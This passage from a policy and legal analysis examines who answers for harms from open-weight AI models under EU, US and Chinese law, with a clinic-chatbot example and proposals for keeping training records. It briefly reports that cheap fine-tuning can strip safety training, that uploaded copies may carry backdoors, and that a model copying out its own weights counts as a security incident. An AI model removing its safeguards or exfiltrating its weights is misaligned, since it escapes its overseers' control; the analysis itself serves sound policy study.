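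A third party can also publish a corrected version. When asked about Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an IEEE Spectrum article, Hugging Face said it encouraged people to use Safe Stable Diffusion, which identifies and suppresses inappropriate images. A deployer considering such a replacement has to decide whether to trust its maker, because an uploaded copy can contain a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. Without an official steward to vouch for the file, the deployer may not be able to tell a genuine repair from an attack.

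### Measures that have to come before release

Since so little can be repaired after release, some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues review several recent experiments, including work by O'Brien, one of their co-authors. Filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. They resisted it considerably better than models that had undergone unlearning. O'Brien's filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

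Filtering has failed in other cases, including Wallace and colleagues' tests on gpt-oss. The results so far suggest that it works when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking skills without also removing the skills that defenders need. O'Brien also found that a filtered model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant text, such as a scientific paper. An attacker with suitable data may be able to run even thousands of steps of fine-tuning in minutes, for tens of dollars.

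In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group access or offers the model through its own service, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. Until then, it can still correct or withdraw the model. Moonshot had the same opportunity during the twelve days it sold Kimi K3.1 Pro before the promised release of the weights, whether or not safety was the reason for the wait.

Researchers are also studying ways to share a model without giving up full control. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. However, Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only tens of millions of weights,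 far fewer than a leading model has.

Özcan and colleagues would make each step towards openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. They acknowledge that no common standard exists for such evidence, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

A trial period also misses faults that are found after it ends. Thiel reported abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data 14 months after Runway released the model, so a few weeks of limited access would probably not have exposed the problem. Checking the dataset against lists of known abuse material before training could have caught many of these images. LAION had used its own automatic filters when it built the dataset, and it now recommends that anyone collecting training images from the web also use such lists.

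## Whom does the law hold to account after an open release?

A developer that abandons a model may still have legal duties for it. Regulations set out what developers must document and report, and a public authority can fine those that don't comply. Liability law determines who has to compensate an injured person. The European Union (EU) has written detailed new rules in both areas, but several of them did not yet apply on 5 December 2026.

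The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and the systems people build with them. It has especially strict rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment or medicine. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
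| AI Act, general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

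### What the AI Act excuses open-source developers from

The AI Act places most duties for a model on its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer outside the EU counts as a provider if it uploads a model to a public site where people in the EU can download it, but the site that hosts the file does not count as one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

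A provider of a general-purpose model normally has five duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The act exempts open-source developers from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the public summary.

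To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires further permission once a product reaches a certain number of users. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version but may not charge for access to the model itself.

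The EU reasons that publishing the weights and this information already makes a model highly transparent, but that is only partly true for someone investigating an incident. The technical documentation would describe how the developer trained and tested the model, which the weights don't reveal. The Commission says it kept the requirement for a public summary of the training data because an open release may disclose little about that data. But a summary would probably not identify a single web page with a wrong dose.

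These exemptions don't apply to a model that poses what the act calls systemic risk, which means it could have serious effects across the EU on, for example, public health or security. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model has all the usual duties even if the model is open-source. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

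This limit makes sense because the exemption rests on transparency, and publishing a model's weights does not make a dangerous capability safer. A provider can try to show that its model lacks the capabilities that create systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. Rejecting that argument is especially sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

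Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect them to retrain the models when that is impossible, or to recover information about training data that no longer exists. But they must disclose and justify such gaps, so someone must still be available to answer for the model.

The act mostly exempts open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, unless they are high-risk, fall under its transparency rules or do something it prohibits. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms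 that the open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices.

A supplier can break the new rules without intending such images if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must include a way to correct reported misuse, but the developer of an open-weight image generator cannot correct misuse in copies that other people run. It is unclear how far the prohibitions apply to someone who publishes only weights, because they cover AI systems and a weights file may not be one.

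### Reporting an incident and its cause

The provider of a model with systemic risk must, under the European Union's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* of the act, track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must cover possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

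- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself.

This part of the act does not explicitly require anyone to find the root cause. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance, does call for a root-cause analysis in signatories' incident reports. The analysis should describe the outputs behind the incident and what contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

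The provider of an open-weight model may be unable to write much of this analysis, because whoever ran the model has the inputs. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release. The code encourages their developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and telling other businesses about the risks.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance separates the reporting rule for high-risk systems from the one for models. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (European Union, 2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This would protect evidence that investigators need. But the rules that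 define high-risk systems are among those the EU postponed, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

Many incidents fall under neither reporting rule. If the pharmacy's assistant runs on a model below the systemic-risk threshold and is not itself high-risk, the AI Act does not require anyone to report the wrong dose. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, might.

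The postponed rules also require anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and technical access the provider needs. The act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A business that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model will therefore need an agreement with the developer, which could be hard to get if the developer has abandoned the model. The text does not cover what to do if the developer no longer exists.

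### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the new version. The Commission's test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, it uses the amount of computing:

*C*<sub>modification</sub> > *C*<sub>original</sub> / 3

Here *C* is the number of operations used in training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model.

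The threshold is relative because the same extra training data takes more computing power on a larger model. A modifier that crosses it must document only its own changes and the data it added, but if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess risks and report serious incidents.

Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5, appears to cross the threshold. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's training, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, the Commission would probably regard the company as a provider.

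The Commission acknowledges that few modifiers do anything on this scale. It describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking and wants to spare small businesses the burden of full compliance. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can take minutes of training, yet it may change the model's risks more than months of training in another language. The Commission's underlying test could cover such a change, but its practical guide does not.

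The threshold could also miss a series of changes. Suppose five companies in turn each add training equal to 30% of the original model's. Together they have added 150% of the original training, but none of them has crossed the threshold.

### Who has to compensate an injured person

The AI Act's fines don't go to victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a right to compensation. They have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

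The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosing evidence. An open-weight model released in 2025 and a chatbot built on it in 2027 may therefore come under different directives.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the preamble excludes information and "the mere source code of software". A developer might argue that a file of weights is only information until someone runs it. No court appears to have decided this, and the argument seems weaker if the developer also supplies the software to run it.

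Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the victim doesn't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work at all. Someone who lost money to a fraudulent email would have to claim under another law.

#### Free software and commercial activity

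The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, uploading software to an open repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. Nonprofits that supply free software are normally outside the directive too. But supplying software for a price is commercial, and so, in most cases, is supplying it in exchange for personal data. A company can also act commercially when it gives a product away, for example in a promotional campaign.

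A university that publishes a model for research would probably not be liable under the directive. A company such as Moonshot, which sells access to a model and also publishes the weights, would find it much harder to claim that the release was unrelated to its business. The AI Act's exemption for open-source developers allows them to sell optional services, so the same company could be exempt from the act's documentation duties but still liable for a defect under the directive.

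A manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the software's author is not. If the software is commercial, the injured person can claim from both. A business that uses an open-weight model may therefore have to pay for a fault that arose when someone else trained the model.

#### Control after release

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, and that cause is still within its control. A developer's defence can therefore depend on whether it controls a published model, and the directive's two tests for control fit open weights awkwardly.

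Under one test, a manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification. An open-source licence permits everyone to modify the model, so on a literal reading the developer would control every derivative. The preamble points towards a narrower reading, since merely making it technically possible to add a component does not count as consent. But a licence goes further by also giving legal permission.

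The other test is whether the manufacturer can supply updates. An active developer can, though under the preamble it would not be liable when an owner ignores a security update. A company that has lost interest in a model may still be able to, but one that has closed cannot. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a developer that could have corrected a known fault and didn't may lose a defence.

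Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law doesn't define the term, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk. The amount of computing used for the modification doesn't matter, so a small fine-tune that turns a general assistant into a medical adviser could well qualify.

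The modifier can escape this liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not change. This is harder to prove for a neural network than for a car, because fine-tuning with LoRA can change how the whole model behaves even though it leaves the original weights untouched. The modifier's best evidence would probably be a comparison showing that the original model makes the same mistake just as often.

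### When the evidence is missing

An injured person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. In a case about an AI model, the defendant might have to summarize the relevant training data as well as hand over the raw files.

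The directive also allows courts to presume some of what the injured person would otherwise have to prove.

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
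| The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. In a case about an AI system, the injured person does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. Selling a product that cannot keep logs required by EU or national law counts as breaking a safety rule.

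These rules work best when the defendant has the records. A closed developer that refuses to produce its reward scores risks a finding that its model was defective. But the directive only covers disclosure by the parties to the case and leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law. If the patient sues the business that built a chatbot, and that business hands over everything it has, the court cannot apply the first rule in the table because the original developer stays silent.

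The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove can still help, because it applies even when the defendant has cooperated. The injured person needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant then has to rebut the presumption without the developer's records, so it bears much of the disadvantage of not having them. This seems harsh on a small business, but of the two, only the business chose the model.

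The presumption also matters less than it first appears, because the patient has to prove that the product was defective, not which stage of training made it so. A chatbot that repeatedly gives dangerous advice may be defective whatever the reason, and anyone with the weights and the prompt can demonstrate that it does so. The root cause matters more when the business that paid the patient tries to recover the money from its supplier. By then, the patient may have received compensation without anyone having found out why the model gave the advice.

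### An example: the clinic's chatbot

Suppose a developer outside the EU trains a general-purpose model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and publishes it in January 2027 under an open-source licence. The developer also sells access to the model. It closes that summer. A small software company in the EU uses 10<sup>21</sup> operations to fine-tune the model on medical conversations and sells the resulting chatbot to a clinic. In October, the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. The patient has a heart attack and suffers permanent damage.

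Under the AI Act, the software company would become a provider of the model only if its training exceeded a third of the original:

10<sup>25</sup> / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The company's fine-tuning used 10<sup>21</sup>, about 3,300 times less. If the company did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the lowest possible threshold would be a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, still about 33 times what it used. The company is therefore not a provider of the model on either calculation, though it is the provider of the chatbot.

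Training the original model took exactly 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the act presumes systemic risk only above that number. The developer would therefore have qualified for the open-source exemptions unless the Commission had designated the model as posing a systemic risk. If training had taken 1% more operations, the developer would have needed technical documentation, a process for reporting incidents and a representative in the EU. Developers can estimate their computing from the hardware or from the model's architecture, so two honest estimates could fall on different sides of the threshold.

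None of this determines who has to compensate the patient. Under the Product Liability Directive, the best claim is probably against the software company.

| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Evidence it is likely to have |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | It made the chatbot and answers for the model inside it | Fine-tuning data, change log and test results |
| Clinic | Negligence or contract under national law; product liability if it presents the chatbot as its own | The patient's conversation, other usage logs and perhaps the system prompt |
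| Original developer | It made a defective component and supplied it commercially | Pretraining data, reward scores and checkpoints, if they survive |

The software company could try to show that the original model gives the same advice. This might help the company defend itself as a modifier of the model, but it also manufactured the finished chatbot and is liable for the components it built in. The comparison would be more useful in a claim against the developer, which no longer exists. If the law had required the developer to have an EU representative for its model, the patient might have been able to sue that representative, because the directive can make a representative liable for a foreign manufacturer's product.

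The patient can ask the court to order the software company and the clinic to disclose their records. If the chatbot gives similar advice when an expert reruns it with the same prompt and settings, the patient has strong evidence of a defect without the developer's files. The patient would still need to show, using medical evidence rather than details of the model's training, that going to hospital sooner would probably have prevented some of the damage.

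If EU law treats the chatbot as a medical device and the company ignored the safety requirements, the patient could also rely on the presumption that a product that breaks such requirements is defective. If the software company is insolvent, the claim against the clinic becomes more important. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from anyone else.

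### Liability in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. An injured person would usually rely on state law, and who is liable could differ between states.

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report incidents involving the most powerful models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

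Neither law exempts open-weight models. But SB 53 requires only basic facts and a short description of the incident, not a root-cause analysis, and its list of critical incidents focuses on catastrophic harm and loss of control. The clinic's model would be far too small for SB 53 to apply, and one patient's heart attack would not normally be a critical safety incident.

To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the injury. A developer that published a general-purpose model could argue that it had no connection with the clinic and could not foresee the particular use. But people often ask chatbots medical questions, so a court might find the general danger foreseeable. The patient would still need evidence of what the developer did wrong, such as ignoring dangerous answers in its own tests.

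A negligence claim against the developer is harder to win when a criminal chose to misuse the model. US courts often treat an intentional crime as an intervening cause that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A developer that knew its model could help attackers break into hospitals, and released it without reasonable precautions, might therefore remain liable for such an attack. The EU's product liability directive offers developers less protection, since a third party's part in the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect.

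Some states also require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers they discover after a sale. An influential summary of US law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, asks four things:

1. Does the seller know, or should it know, that the product poses a substantial risk?
2. Can it identify the people who need a warning, and are they probably unaware of the risk?
3. Can it reach them with a warning they can act on?
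4. Is the risk serious enough to justify the effort?

The developer of a closed model can email its customers, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy, so a court might decide that it had no duty to contact each user. But posting a warning on the download page takes almost no effort, and a developer that knew of a serious fault would struggle to justify leaving the page unchanged. The same summary sets a much higher bar for requiring recalls, which would achieve little with open weights anyway.

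American procedure helps someone seeking the developer's records, because a party can use a subpoena to demand documents from a person or company in the United States that is not part of the case. The injured person could therefore sue only the clinic and still demand records from an American developer. A subpoena can't recover records that the developer has lawfully deleted, and getting records from a company abroad is slower and less certain.

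#### What courts have decided

By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for injuries caused by a copy that someone else ran. Two rulings in copyright cases against such developers don't settle who answers for a dangerous output. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training its Llama models on books. That November, the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' claims against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion.

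The closest American case on physical harm involved a closed service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed the chatbot company Character.AI for her son's suicide and also sued Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including the argument that Google had supplied a component of the product. An open-weight developer could face a similar argument. But the judge ruled only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any final ruling on liability.

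Newer cases may be more relevant to AI agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over attacks by its agents. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. The suit against OpenAI also involves a developer that ran its own agents and held the records, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. A ruling against OpenAI might therefore have little bearing on a developer whose model somebody else downloaded.

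### Federal tests and controls

The US government has moved towards checking powerful models before release. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review, which focuses on the model's hacking abilities. The framework initially left out open-weight models, but WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they matched the leading closed models.

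The government does not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders may not know what it tests or whether a particular model passed. A test of hacking abilities would also probably miss a fault such as the chatbot's advice on chest pain.

Other federal measures depend on the developer still controlling the model. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system. A developer cannot do this to downloaded copies, so applying the requirement to open-weight models could amount to banning their release.

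Export controls are similarly limited once a model's weights are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June. The order required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have switched off the copies other people had downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if the government applies them at the right points.

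### China's rules for open-source developers

Many leading open-weight models come from China, where the main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 2023. Özcan and colleagues write that these rules apply to both open and closed models, but that they mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with issues particular to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour.

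China's interim measures on generative AI mainly regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem, for instance by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. The measures don't cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A company that runs its own public chatbot in China therefore has these duties for that service. Its duties for the same model's weights are less clear once other people have downloaded them, especially if they run the model abroad.

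Chinese law can also make it harder to investigate an incident elsewhere. Under the Data Security Law, companies in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court without the government's approval. If the clinic's model had come from a Chinese developer that still existed and wanted to help, the developer might have needed permission to send its training records to a court in the patient's country.

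## Who should bear the responsibility, and how could the evidence be kept?

In the clinic's case, the law would probably make the software company pay, because the patient can still reach it. Whether the company ought to pay became part of a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face, signed a letter defending open release, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that modified versions of a published model "are difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose a ban.

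Somebody still has to answer for those versions, but responsibility is especially hard to assign in two cases. In the first, the fault lies in the original training and the developer has closed. In the second, the original training gave the model a dangerous ability but taught it to refuse to use it, and a modifier then weakened those refusals with fine-tuning that looked harmless.

### Responsibility follows control

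Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* would divide responsibility according to what each party could have changed. Developers would answer for testing and release, platforms for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety. Car makers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for a crash the customer then causes.

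Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous.

The International Center for Law & Economics offers an economic version of the same idea, which would place liability on whoever can reduce the harm most effectively and cheaply. That will often be the deployer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may make AI less safe, would also place product liability on deployers of modified models.

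A deployer can control a product without understanding it. The clinic's supplier could have stopped its chatbot from discussing chest pain, but it couldn't inspect the training that made the advice dangerous. Contracts may not correct this imbalance. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between a developer and a modifier can change which of them bears the risk. After an open release, the only contract is usually the licence, and common licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT disclaim the developer's liability. The modifier agreed to that disclaimer, but an injured patient did not.

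A licence also gives the developer little control over what others do. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

### The developer answers for harm it could foresee

A developer that publishes weights knows that it can't take them back, so one can treat this loss of control as a reason for greater care before release rather than an excuse afterwards. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from legal claims. Choi argues that giving something valuable to the public doesn't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

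In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes account of a model's benefits as well as its risks. An abstract of the article in The ALI Adviser adds that only negligence is broad and flexible enough to cover the different ways a developer can cause harm, including open-source release and poor protection of weights.

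Developers can argue that a person who deliberately gets around a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only against sophisticated attempts, since a developer could otherwise build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. With that limit, the defence would offer little protection to developers of open-weight models, because research cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) found that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training.

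But if nearly all misuse is foreseeable in this loose sense, foreseeability alone isn't enough to decide who pays. The injured person should also have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, for example by testing a version without safeguards or delaying the release.

A developer's carelessness is difficult to show without its files. As a partial solution, Ramakrishnan proposes letting the injured person take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, or behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime. Someone with the weights and the conversation could show either of these even if the training records no longer existed.

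### Strict liability for ultrahazardous AI

American law calls activities ultrahazardous if they remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite, and makes whoever carries them out pay for the harm regardless of their precautions. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI fits this description, because models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If the law treated it this way, judges and juries would no longer have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months, and AI companies couldn't leave the costs of accidents to other people.

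Porcaro would make the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. The article doesn't discuss open weights, and its argument applies to them only in part. If an attacker runs a downloaded model at home, the attacker is both host and user, so this rule wouldn't cover the developer. To hold the developer liable, a court would have to treat publishing the weights as an ultrahazardous activity in itself.

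Ramakrishnan gives an example that counts against a general rule of strict liability for misuse. A model teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. The developer would owe the stolen money under that rule, a result Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject. Porcaro's proposal seems to have the same problem, since it would also make the company hosting the model liable. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical harm, so it might not cover stolen money or data.

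### Duties that depend on capability

Anthropic published a reply to the industry letter by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. But he wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that developers should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

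The signatories expect openness to improve safety because a wide community will find and fix weaknesses, as it does in open-source software. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to reduce safety in some fields. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The comparison with software also seems weak for open weights, because finding a fault in a model is much easier than getting a repair into every copy.

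David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the tests themselves and calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026). He expects long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China will cooperate at least on biological weapons because it is also at risk.

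Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models, which invites suspicion about their motives. It also reports critics' fears that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Those fears are a good reason to exempt less capable models, but developers of open models have raised some of the same safety concerns. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written partly by staff of Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. It recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer loses control at release. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

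If Tse and colleagues are right, a model's openness matters. A closed model might pass a test because of safeguards that would no longer work if its weights were published. The same duty to test could still apply to open and closed models, but tests for an open release should cover versions altered for misuse, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

### How the positions handle the two hard cases

| Position | The developer has closed | Training and fine-tuning both contributed |
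|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | The deployer and platform carry the burden, because only they can still act | Developer and modifier share it, in proportions the principle doesn't fix |
| Developer answers for foreseeable harm | The right party may be liable but unable to pay | The developer answers if it should have expected this kind of fine-tuning |
| Strict liability for host and user | Both can be made to pay without proof of carelessness | The developer and modifier escape unless they also host or use the model |
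| Duties that depend on capability | Test results may survive, but nobody has to pay the victim | Tests of the original may not apply to the altered copy |

The last problem is common. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a model can pass its safety tests even though its later derivatives would fail them, and that there is no mechanism for testing those derivatives before use. The original developer can't test thousands of unknown derivatives, but it can test the model after typical kinds of fine-tuning, and each modifier can retest its own version.

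Even complete records won't always show how to divide the blame. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer in none of its runs, the fine-tuned model gives one in 20%, and the same fine-tuning on a different base model produces none. Both the base model and the fine-tuning were necessary, and no calculation can split the 20 percentage points between them. A court would have to consider instead what each party could reasonably have done.

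Combining the positions seems more workable than choosing one. Only the most capable models would be tested before release. The business that sells the product could compensate the victim, then recover money from a careless developer or modifier. If the developer has closed, the business would bear the whole loss, which gives it a reason to prefer better-documented models. To recover anything from a developer that still exists, it would need evidence of what that developer did.

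### Ways to keep the evidence

Six measures could help to preserve that evidence or to replace what a missing developer would have provided.

| Measure | What it would preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to retain training records | Data, change logs, reward scores and checkpoints, while the developer exists | Storage |
| Deposit with a third party | The same records after the developer closes | Storage and security |
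| Signed lineage records | The parent of each model and the name of its modifier | Administration by platforms and modifiers |
| Named steward | The model's official page, fault reports and a copy of the weights | Staff |
| Insurance or compensation fund | Nothing directly, though an insurer could demand records | Premiums or a levy |
| Public investigating body | Whatever others still hold when it orders them to keep it | Specialist staff and computing |

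#### A duty to retain training records

*AI Integrity* (2026), which is about preventing backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, describes a more detailed record than the change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend. At every training step, a developer might store some or all of the weights before and after the update, the data batch, the settings, the random seeds and other details of the calculation. For pretraining data, it would also keep the source addresses and collection times.

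A rough estimate shows which of these records a developer could afford to keep, assuming that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month:

- Six trillion tokens of text, the amount in Olmo 3's collection, take up about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token. Storing them would cost about $5,800 a year.
- One copy of a model with three trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 6 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A hundred checkpoints would cost about $144,000 a year.
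- Saving the weights at each of 100,000 training steps would cost about $144 million a year.

A large developer could easily afford the first two. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, it would also need to save the training program's internal state, which could make each checkpoint several times larger. A small developer could keep its data, change log and a few checkpoints, so a reasonable duty to keep records would increase with the size of the model.

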